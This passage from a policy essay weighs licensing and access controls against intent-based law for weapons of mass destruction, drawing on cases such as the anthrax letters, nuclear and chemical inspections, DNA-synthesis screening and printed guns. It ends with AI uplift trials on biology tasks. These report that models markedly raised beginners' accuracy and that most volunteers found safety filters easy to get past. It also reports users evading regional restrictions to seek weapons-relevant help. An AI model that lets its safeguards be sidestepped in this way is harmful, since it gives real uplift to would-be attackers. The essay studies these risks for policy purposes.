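Investigators spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the case. They used new genetic methods to trace the spores to one flask at an army research institute in Maryland. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, had sent the letters alone. Prosecutors were preparing to seek a charge of using a weapon of mass destruction when he killed himself in July 2008. No court tested the evidence, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not prove where the spores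 came from.

If Ivins was guilty, advance controls on outsiders would not have stopped him, because he had authorised access. The US Department of Justice cites emails from before the attacks that showed growing mental health problems, but many people have such problems and never hurt anyone, so his employer could hardly have predicted an anthrax attack from them. The restrictions on access did help later, because once investigators had identified the flask, they could concentrate on the few people who had been able to reach it. They could not have narrowed the suspects this way if anthrax had been on sale to everybody.

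### Plots since 2025

The clearest recent success for intent-based law is the case of Michail Chkhikvishvili, a Georgian who led a neo-Nazi group called the Maniac Murder Cult. He planned to have a man dressed as Santa Claus hand out poisoned sweets to children from racial minorities in New York, according to OC Media's *US court sentences Georgian national to 15 years in prison*. He later changed the target to Jewish children in Brooklyn. The man he tried to recruit worked for the FBI. Chkhikvishvili pleaded guilty in November 2025, and a judge sentenced him in May 2026, according to Townhall's *Leader of 'Maniac Murder Cult' Gets 15 Years* (2026).

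The FBI learned about the plot because he needed somebody to carry it out. But the police didn't stop everything he had started. Prosecutors linked a handbook he distributed to a mass stabbing in Turkey in 2024 and a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 that killed a 16-year-old.

In November 2025, police in India stopped a doctor at a toll plaza and found illegal weapons in his car. The Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that investigators have since accused him and two other men of planning to poison people with ricin for the Islamic State, and say he had turned his home into a laboratory. No court has tested these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* points out. According to the investigators, the plot involved foreign handlers, recruits, payments and weapons deliveries, any of which might have attracted attention.

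People who work alone leave fewer traces. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) reports that Jeff Levenderis, an Ohio man, kept ricin in a coffee can for about ten years until somebody found it in 2011, after he had lost his house. Another man's ricin was found in a Las Vegas hotel room in 2008, after he had gone to hospital with breathing problems. His cousin had known about it and told nobody. The police did not discover the poison in either case by noticing a plan to use it.

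A criminal record can give the police an earlier reason to act. In 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Brandon Baxter for possessing ricin as a restricted person, according to WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026). He had been convicted over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge in Ohio. If the accusation is true, the ban on possession by restricted persons gave prosecutors an easier charge but didn't stop him from getting the ricin.

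An anonymous attacker can also keep attacking long after the police start looking for him. Since 2024, American investigators had been looking for someone who sent hundreds of threatening letters, many of them containing white powder, to election officials and others. Townhall's *Oklahoma Man Arrested in Nationwide White Powder Letter Case Targeting Election Officials* (2026) reports that they arrested a 67-year-old Oklahoma man in November 2026. The powder was harmless, but if it had been anthrax, people could have died two years before the arrest.

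The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) begins with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August on suspicion of using AI to plan a school attack. The count shows that violent people use chatbots, as they use phones and maps, but it doesn't show how many of the plots would have failed without AI.

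Talking to a chatbot can also reveal a person's intent to the company that runs it. According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026), OpenAI told the FBI about a former Goldman Sachs analyst's ChatGPT conversations, which contained threats against his ex-girlfriend, and a court gave him eight years' probation. The company had something definite to report because he had written down what he wanted to do to a particular person.

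Biological research is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that might have helped to develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, a scientist wanted help applying for a grant for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic concluded that the experiments would take place at a military institute. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company banned the accounts even though it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, since similar work can lead to vaccines.

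Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings, called them examples of state-sponsored weapons developers at work, a stronger conclusion than Anthropic reached. The scientists had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. That is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country who wanted to make a vaccine might do the same. Anthropic's bans may therefore have stopped the development of a weapon, a vaccine or neither. A law that applied only when intent was clear would have let all five projects continue.

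### Counting the attacks

After the Tokyo attack, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these forecasts about 25 years later, when terrorists had still carried out no such attack on anything near the scale people feared.

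The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from news reports, lists roughly 200,000 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, of which 33 used biological agents. Those 33 attacks killed nine people, so at least 24 of them killed nobody. They injured about 800, nearly all of them the diners in Oregon. Large organisations weren't much more effective than individuals. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on its weapons, and its two main sarin attacks killed about 22 people. Anders Breivik, acting alone with a bomb and guns, killed 77 people in Norway in 2011.

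These figures are reassuring about the past, but they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. A database compiled from the news in 1994 would have missed the toxin that Aum Shinrikyo sprayed around Tokyo in 1990. The Maryland database also excludes plots that the police stopped before anyone tried to carry them out, so it can't show what share of all plots succeed or whether lone plotters succeed more often than groups.

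The record is also too short to show how likely a rare disaster is. No terrorist has yet killed 1,000 people with one of these weapons. If the chance of such an attack had been 5% every year since the Tokyo attack, the chance of seeing none in 31 years would still be about one in five. At 1% a year, it would be about 73%. The lack of a catastrophe is good evidence that the yearly risk isn't very high, but the record is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. Differences of that size decided whether a licence was worth its cost in the fabricator example.

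Past attackers also had weaker tools. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed mainly for lack of practical skill, which a fabricator or a capable AI model might supply. Anthropic has seen something like this in computer crime, where individuals used AI to attack many victims in campaigns that would have required a team of specialists a year earlier. Computer crime is an imperfect guide to biology, because a biological attacker also has to grow the germs.

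### Who would want mass destruction?

Of these attackers, only Aum Shinrikyo clearly wanted to bring down society. The Rajneeshees wanted to win an election. The US Department of Justice thought Ivins acted partly because his life's work appeared likely to fail unless something unexpected happened.

Most terrorists have reasons to avoid weapons of mass destruction. In *The Ultimate Terrorists* (1999), the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern argued that terrorists could long have killed more people than they did. Weapons of mass destruction are hard to get and use, their effects are uncertain, and they may turn supporters against a group. In *Choice of Weapons*, a Foresight Institute review of the book, Bryan Bruns expected nanotechnology weapons to remain a smaller danger than germs and chemicals for a long time for the same reasons, and he suggested designing the technology to keep such weapons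 unattractive. His argument is sound while the weapons are difficult to make. If a fabricator made them easy to produce, the only remaining deterrent would be the fear of losing supporters, which doesn't affect attackers who have no supporters.

The number of people who would want mass destruction may also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because totalitarian governments and ideologies produce many of the people who might want to destroy civilisation. His example is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a young scientist invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, surveillance on the scale of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which is meant to catch such attackers, could also create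 some.

This worry is reasonable, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Ćirković could answer that the sect was itself totalitarian, since he applies the term to ideologies as well as governments, but a definition that broad makes his claim hard to test.

Aum Shinrikyo's history suggests a more gradual process. According to Bleek, about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Each crime made the next easier to commit and leaving harder to do without risking prison. This supports Drexler's expectation that violent movements give warning before they attempt mass murder, at least when the attacker belongs to such a movement.

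### Ten attackers among ten million people

Suppose 10 million people own fabricators and 10 of them are attackers. A screening test flags 99% of attackers and clears 99% of innocent people. It will probably catch all 10 attackers, or miss one at most, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people.

Let *b* be the share of attackers in the population, *s* the share of attackers whom the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

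*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is 1 in a million, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, so the answer is about 1 in 10,000. A flagged person is about a hundred times more likely to be an attacker than before the test, but is still almost certainly innocent. Police who arrested everyone flagged would jail about 10,000 innocent people for each attacker.

They couldn't investigate everyone on it thoroughly either. In the anthrax case, investigators scrutinised just over 1,000 people, at an average of roughly 600 hours each. At that rate, investigating 100,000 people would take 60 million hours, or a year's work for 30,000 investigators.

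Officials could give the flagged people further tests, or flag only those who clearly state an intent to kill. The last row of this table assumes a strict test of that kind, which catches three attackers in ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a million:

| Test | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 99% test | About 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
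| Two independent 99% tests | About 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Three independent 99% tests | About 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Strict test for clear intent | 3 | 10 | 1 in 4 |

The rows with several tests are too optimistic, because real tests are seldom independent. Steven Hatfill, whom investigators wrongly suspected of sending the anthrax letters, had worked at the army institute with access to the same strain. He seemed to know how someone might carry out such an attack, and he had several prescriptions for the antibiotic that treats anthrax. These facts looked damning together, but people in biological defence often know such things because of their work, and the US Department of Justice accepts that the prescriptions were also consistent with treatment for an infection he had. Genetic evidence eventually cleared him, and the government paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million.

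The strict test is close to what defenders of intent-based law want. It leaves almost everyone alone, and the police could investigate 13 people properly. But it also misses seven attackers, which a society can tolerate if each might stab someone, but perhaps not if each might destroy a city.

Licensing reduces the number of false alarms, but each person flagged is just as likely to be innocent. If only 100,000 people could own an unrestricted machine, and attackers were as rare among them as in the general population, a 99% accurate test would flag about 1,000 innocent people and probably no attackers. Officials could check 1,000 people far more easily than 100,000.

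The response to a flag matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, most of them presumably unrelated to weapons. Nobody could arrest that many people, but losing an account harms someone much less than losing their freedom, even if they did nothing wrong.

A supplier can often respond even more mildly. The employee who grew suspicious of Harris could have called the laboratory he claimed to be buying for, which would have exposed his lie and would have delayed an honest customer by a few minutes. A call to the Rajneeshees' laboratory or Ivins's institute, however, would have confirmed that the customer was entitled to the germs.

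## How licensing and access controls have performed

Advance controls range from a phone call to check where a customer works to much heavier government controls, some of which have run for more than half a century. We can compare them by the bottleneck each relies on, what it has demonstrably stopped, and how much it burdens lawful users. It is harder to tell whether a control caused a good result or merely coincided with it, because when an attack doesn't happen, there is no record of why.

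### Nuclear material

Nuclear controls have the best bottleneck to target, because making a bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium and, as Reynolds pointed out, a large and conspicuous plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) focuses on the material. Governments declare how much they have, and inspectors check the accounts, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect quickly if a country diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that the country could make a bomb.

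Bookkeeping alone can't show whether 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount inspectors are looking for, is missing from a large plant. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have caught some governments hiding nuclear activity and missed others, and they can't force a government to stop. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme. Most countries have since accepted wider inspections. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2025, the agency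 reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to bomb grade. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran restricted inspections, and for months the agency couldn't confirm where the uranium was.

The record against private groups is better, and none is known to have obtained enough material for a nuclear bomb. The IAEA's database lists more than 4,000 incidents since 1993 involving lost, stolen or misplaced nuclear and other radioactive material, and about 350 of them probably involved trafficking or malicious use. In one of the most serious, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1994. The controls at its source had already failed, and ordinary policing stopped the sale.

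Inspections cost member governments roughly €150 million a year. They take almost nothing from the public, since nobody needs plutonium at home.

It is less certain that inspections have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today only nine do. But some countries decided against the bomb because an ally protected them or because it cost too much. The sect Aum Shinrikyo offers a better test of whether scarce material prevents attacks, because the same people, with the same motives and money, tried several kinds of weapon. In 1993 the sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium. It never came close to building a bomb, but in 1994 it killed people with sarin, whose ingredients it had bought through a front company. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect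 of scarce material, since a nuclear bomb is also harder to make than sarin.

### Chemical weapons

The ingredients of chemical weapons are easier to get because industry uses many of them to make plastics, pesticides and medicines. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the 1993 convention, relies instead on inspectors being able to count the large plants and stockpiles that an army needs to fight with poison gas.

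By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But those countries had agreed to give up their weapons, and the total includes only what they declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the Novichok attack in Salisbury, for which Britain blamed the Russian state. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects, but none has ever done so.

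The burden on industry is light. Companies report what they make, and an inspection of an ordinary chemical plant lasts about a day. The OPCW inspects roughly 240 of about 5,000 eligible plants a year, so the average plant can expect a visit about every 20 years. This may discourage a government from converting a large factory to weapons production, but it does little to stop a small group, which wouldn't declare its laboratory. The Islamic State made mustard gas in territory that inspectors couldn't safely enter.

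### Explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are chemicals that people can misuse to make bombs at home, and there is hardly any single point at which governments can control their supply. Disinfectants, shampoos and nail polish removers contain low concentrations of some of them. From September 2014 the European Union restricted the public's access to stronger forms. Each country could ban sales to the public, require a licence or, for a few chemicals, just have the seller register each sale. Sellers also had to report suspicious purchases, thefts and large losses.

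The clearest success of these controls in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) comes from Germany. In 2015 a shop there reported a suspicious purchase by a customer who was said to have used a false identity, and the report helped police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. Intent-based law most often lacks someone who notices a plotter in time, and in this case an advance control provided one.

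It is much harder to judge whether restricting sales prevented attacks. Attacks with home-made explosives increased after 2013, as did deaths. The European Commission counted at least 195 people killed and over 1,000 injured between November 2015 and May 2017. That total overstates the harm the explosives caused, because gunmen killed most of the victims in Paris in November 2015. The Islamic State was directing and inspiring attacks in Europe at the time, so the increase doesn't prove that the restrictions failed. There might have been more bombs without the restrictions. One country that had faced many attempts reported that police cases involving precursors fell by a third.

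The European Commission acknowledged that it couldn't separate the effect of the rules from that of other counterterrorism measures, and that some countries had only recently begun to apply them. In its consultations, 94% of those who gave a view thought the rules had limited the public's access to some extent. But only 24 of the 273 businesses approached for one survey replied, and few of those were shops.

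The costs to businesses are clearer. The best estimate was €17.3 million a year, mainly for training staff, within a range of €4.6 million to €29.9 million. This is close to the $20 million a year in the invented example of fabricator licences. National authorities put the cost of one recent attack at more than €100 million, so preventing one such attack about every six years would offset what businesses spend on the rules. At the highest estimate, the rules would have to prevent one about every three years.

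Few members of the public seem to have missed the chemicals badly. Across the EU, they applied for fewer than 1,000 licences and received fewer than 500. Officials often refused because a weaker product would do the job. These figures leave out people in countries with a ban, who could not apply for a licence. Some hobbyists also had to pay for substitutes.

The main weakness was the number of sellers. Many shops didn't realise they sold restricted products, and many websites made no checks. In one country, more than a quarter of about 250 inspections found that a seller had broken the rules on registering sales. Attackers also adapted, and at least one attack involved no restricted product.

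Legislators usually took over a year to restrict another chemical, while an attacker might need only two weeks to prepare. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, describe this delay as a general problem with regulating new technology. They suggest that nanotechnology laws should expire or come up for review at fixed intervals. Review dates would help remove obsolete rules, but officials would also need the power to act between reviews.

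In 2019 the EU replaced its rules with a regulation that sets common limits on public access and keeps the duty to report suspicious purchases, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). The regulation also restricts two more chemicals and requires security screening of licence applicants, including a criminal background check, according to EUbusiness. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 European countries with a ban and eight that license at least some sales.

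The European Commission was still evaluating the new rules in November 2025. Its consultation that spring, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, asked how large a threat alternative chemicals pose and how to control them. The Commission's security strategy, *ProtectEU* (2025), had already promised to review the rules so that they would cover more high-risk chemicals. Officials therefore still worry about substitution more than a decade after the first restrictions.

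### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Biologists once restricted their own work before any government told them to. By 1972 they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a gene from a cancer virus might multiply in bacteria that live in the human gut. Lewis's *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* describes how leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California ended the pause and agreed on precautions, including the most secure laboratories for the most worrying experiments and the use of bacteria too delicate to survive outside them.

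The National Institutes of Health then made the precautions a condition of its grants, so the point of control was research funding. Private companies could have ignored the guidelines, but Reynolds notes that many followed them voluntarily and that standard contracts for licensing inventions also called for compliance.

The recombinant DNA guidelines allowed a new industry to grow, and by 2009 nobody had documented any harm to public health from recombinant DNA. Reynolds calls them the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century and credits them with largely preventing misuse. But as Lewis explains, the scientists who had seen no significant risk turned out to be right, because organisms had been exchanging DNA for millions of years. The lack of harm can therefore hardly be credited to the guidelines, which regulators gradually relaxed until people could legally do some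 of the experiments in a basement.

The claim that the guidelines prevented misuse is weaker still. The Asilomar conference deliberately left biological warfare off its agenda, and in the following years the Soviet Union secretly used recombinant DNA methods in its weapons programme. The guidelines depended on American research grants and scientists' voluntary compliance, so they did not bind the Soviet Union.

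Asilomar's best lesson is that cautious rules can be temporary. Scientists paused their work briefly, then took expensive precautions for some years, dropping them as they learned more. Lewis doubts that this lesson transfers easily to molecular manufacturing. The technology discussed at Asilomar in 1975 already existed, and experiments could show how much containment was enough. Replicators don't exist yet, and no laboratory experiment can show whether someone will misuse a fabricator.

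### Select agents

The American rules on select agents were a response to malice, first to Harris's order for plague and then to the anthrax letters. Laboratories have to register, the FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit. The rules rely on the fact that few laboratories have samples, but they can't fully control access because most of the germs also occur in nature and laboratories abroad keep them too.

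These rules would have made Harris's purchase much harder, but there is no well-documented public case of an attack that they stopped. The FBI turns some applicants away, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Registration also doesn't prevent mistakes. In 2015 the American military discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that staff believed was dead, and that nearly 200 laboratories had received some.

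To measure how the rules affected science, Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, when Congress tightened the law, using a common bacterium outside the rules as a control. The number of papers and the number of scientists writing them both rose, so the rules hadn't shut the field down as some critics had feared. But scientists left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in research on the control bacterium. The largest change was in efficiency, with each paper taking between two and five times as much research money as before.

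That figure probably overstates the cost of the rules. After the anthrax letters, the government spent heavily on defence against germs, and much of the money paid for new laboratories and for researchers who were new to the subject. Such a sudden increase in funding would have produced fewer papers per dollar even without background checks. Still, guards, locks and paperwork cost money, and they could account for a large share of the fivefold increase.

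The rules can also be hard on individuals. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI questioned him, and prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of most of the plague charges but convicted him on 47 counts, most of them about money from research contracts and a few about an improper shipment of plague to Tanzania. He got two years in prison. The case might discourage other scientists from reporting lost vials, which would make everyone less safe.

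### DNA made to order

Guarding samples matters less once scientists can build a virus from its genetic code. Reynolds wrote in 2003 that they could already do this in ordinary laboratories, and he thought the danger perhaps more immediate than that of nanotechnology. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialised companies, which makes those companies a good place for controls. They can compare each order with the DNA of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. Since 2009 many of the largest have done so voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. An attacker would probably try to order from a company outside the consortium.

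The American government approached the problem through its grants, as it had after Asilomar. A 2024 White House framework told scientists with federal money to buy only from companies that screen orders, starting in late April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed in August without a new version. The administration hadn't rejected screening, which its AI Action Plan had endorsed in July. But even a revised framework would bind only people who receive federal money, and an attacker could pay for an order without it.

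Congress could close that gap by regulating the sellers. Several bills would do this, including the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in early 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to write screening rules for the companies. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve.

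Compliance tests have found that screening is uneven and that some companies fill orders they should question. No government or company has publicly credited screening with stopping an attack, though a company that turned away a dangerous customer might well not disclose it. Screening delays most customers only slightly. Companies bear the main cost because they have to pay skilled staff to examine the orders their software flags. When screening is voluntary, competitors can skip this step and be cheaper and faster, which puts companies that screen properly at a disadvantage.

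The bottleneck may also be temporary, because some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make DNA on site. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines, and the 2024 framework asked them to, but the screening might then fail at any laboratory that has one. Household fabricators would create the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Do bottlenecks explain the results?

| Control | Bottleneck | Clearest success | Cost to lawful users | Did the control cause it? |
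|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Plutonium and enriched uranium | No private group has a bomb | Inspections at nuclear sites | Partly, but bombs are also hard to build |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Large plants and stockpiles | Verified destruction of 72,000 tonnes | Reports and rare visits | Partly, since the owners had agreed to it |
| EU precursor rules | Very weak, with many sellers | The Frankfurt plot | About €17.3 million a year | Yes in that case, unclear overall |
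| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Research grants | No documented harm | A pause, then costly precautions | Probably not, as the danger was small |
| Select agent rules | Laboratories with samples | No public case | Costlier research | Unknown |
| DNA synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA | No public case | Short delays and staff time | Unknown |

The table gives some support to the idea that controls work best where a material is scarce or the suppliers are few. Simple arithmetic shows why the number of suppliers matters so much. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of neglecting its checks. The chance that all *n* suppliers do them properly is

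0.99ⁿ

If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of being careless, the chance that all of them are careful is about 90% with 10 suppliers, about 37% with 100, and less than 1 in 20,000 with 1,000. An attacker would still have to find a careless supplier, and might alert a careful one while looking.

Six controls are too few to prove the pattern, especially as they differ in so many other ways. Stronger evidence comes from a bottleneck in the illegal drug trade, which the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied. In 1995 the American government shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. Nothing else changed abruptly enough at that time to explain these effects, so the shutdown almost certainly caused them.

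The effect didn't last. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months, as producers found other sources. Unlike a drug producer, a terrorist has no profitable market to draw new suppliers to him, so a similar closure might delay him for longer, and the police could use the time to find him. But he may need to succeed only once, whereas the government can claim a success against drugs if it makes them scarcer for a year.

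Two cases fit the pattern badly. A bottleneck makes people easier to monitor, but both cases show that someone still has to look in the right place. The Frankfurt plotter could buy what he wanted in an ordinary shop, and the rules helped anyway because an employee paid attention. Iraq's secret programme went unnoticed for years, even though it needed some of the scarcest material in the world, because inspectors checked only the sites Iraq had declared.

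### Which case would a fabricator resemble?

Reynolds thought nanotechnology would be more like an inconspicuous biological programme than a nuclear one, because early research needs no special facilities. But today's experiments have a bottleneck, because they depend on specially made tool molecules that each carry carbon only once. A government could monitor their supply quite easily, though it has no reason to while the experiments are so far from producing a weapon.

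Access to fabricators would therefore be easiest to control while the technology is harmless, and harder to control as the machines improve. The first working fabricators would probably come from a handful of companies, so a licensing law would resemble DNA synthesis screening, with few enough suppliers for inspectors to know each one. Once millions of homes had a fabricator, licensing would be more like the control of explosives precursors. If owners could copy their machines, control would be harder than it is with precursors, because the supply would no longer be limited to what shops had in stock.

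Lewis reports that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposed a treaty giving one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators, machines that can copy themselves. By the arithmetic above, a single supplier gives a 99% chance of proper checks. But anyone who stole one replicator would end the monopoly, and whoever ran the organisation would have enormous power. Kurzweil added that defenders would need replicators to fight malicious ones, so the organisation couldn't refuse to make any.

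Engineers could also create a scarce material by designing fabricators to need an ingredient that only licensed companies sell, as a printer needs its maker's cartridges. Sellers could then watch for unusually large orders. Ten thousand one-kilogram drones would take 10 tonnes of material, while a laptop takes a kilogram or two, so the drone order would stand out. Monitoring orders would not catch a microscopic replicator, which weighs almost nothing until it starts to multiply. The scheme would also fail if a fabricator could make the ingredient itself.

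A licensing law would have to define which machines it covers, and the label "nanotechnology" would be a poor guide. Marchant and colleagues cite Magic Nano, a German bathroom cleaner that left dozens of people complaining of breathing problems in 2006. Activists demanded a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology, but the German government later announced that the product contained none. Marchant and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't single out a product for how it was made unless the method adds to the risk. For a fabricator, this suggests that licensing should depend on what the machine can do, such as whether it can copy itself, rather than on whether it works with molecules. A conventional factory that could make ten thousand armed drones in a week would deserve the same scrutiny.

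### Controlling the design files

Printed guns show how hard it is to control weapon designs rather than the machines that make the weapons. In 2013 an American group put the design of a plastic pistol online, and people downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had it taken down. Copies have circulated ever since. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it and share it, so there is no small group of suppliers for a government to control.

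La Gaceta de Almería's *La Comisión propone una normativa a escala de la UE* describes an EU proposal to criminalize illicitly creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing designs for printing guns. Countries would have to set a maximum sentence of at least two years for these offences, compared with at least eight for making or trafficking illegal guns. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that member governments agreed on their negotiating position on 4 December 2026. The directive would apply only to intentional conduct and would not affect legal gun owners.

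Such a law could let the police arrest someone who has the file before he prints the gun, and it would give websites a reason to remove the file. But leaks would be more harmful with a fabricator weapon. A government can tolerate some printed guns in circulation, because each one still kills only a few people, but it might not be able to tolerate even one leaked design for a replicator.

A fabricator could check each design before building it. A similar check already works for money, as many colour copiers and image programs detect banknotes and block attempts to copy them. This is possible because a forged note has to look like a real one. New weapons can look different from all earlier ones, so a list of forbidden designs would stop people who download a known file but not those who invent something new. The list would still be useful, because far more people can download a design than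 invent one. The check would depend on a few manufacturers building it into every machine, and on owners being unable to make a copy of the machine without it.

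## Experiments on AI assistance to attackers, and the laws proposed in response

Nobody can test how much a fabricator would help an attacker, because nobody has built one. AI models, which are also general-purpose tools that most people use for harmless things, are easier to study. Researchers can give volunteers a model and test whether it makes them better at the kind of work a biological attacker would have to do. Several groups have run such experiments since 2024. Governments have meanwhile passed or proposed laws on the most capable models, though the experiments seem to have had little influence on those laws.

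### How an uplift trial works

The experiments measure uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to cause harm. An attacker without a chatbot still has search engines, textbooks and videos, so researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group gets most of the talented people, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

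Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as working with a virus that doesn't cause disease. Ideally, the people who mark the results don't know which group a volunteer was in.

Small trials can easily mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with AI and 5 of 100 succeed without it. The success rate is twice as high with AI, but if AI made no difference, luck would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if luck would produce it less than one time in twenty. A result that misses this standard doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect.

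### Early trials and tests on paper

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first studies in January 2024. About a dozen small teams spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI reported a larger trial the same month, with 50 trained biologists and 50 students. Those who could use its GPT-4 model scored slightly higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

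These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but the models soon improved. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 one model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions about laboratory problems. That test compared a model with experts, so it couldn't show how much a beginner would benefit from using the model.

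Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic asked beginners who had volunteered, in groups of about eight to ten, to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% and those with the new model averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it hadn't concluded that it definitely was, and released it with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product that July. Both companies acted under their own policies, since no law required them to run the tests or respond to the results.

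Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study in which 57 beginners worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as without it, and the true figure is probably between 2.63 and 6.87. The researchers had scores from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

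The comparison with experts may overstate the beginners' ability, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The researchers also didn't assign everyone at random, since ten volunteers without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. But a fourfold difference is too large to dismiss on these grounds. The models alone often did better than the beginners who were using them, so the volunteers weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

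Nearly 90% of the volunteers also said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the companies' safeguards. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on such safeguards, though a filter might reasonably allow a test question and still block a request for help with an attack.

### A trial in the laboratory

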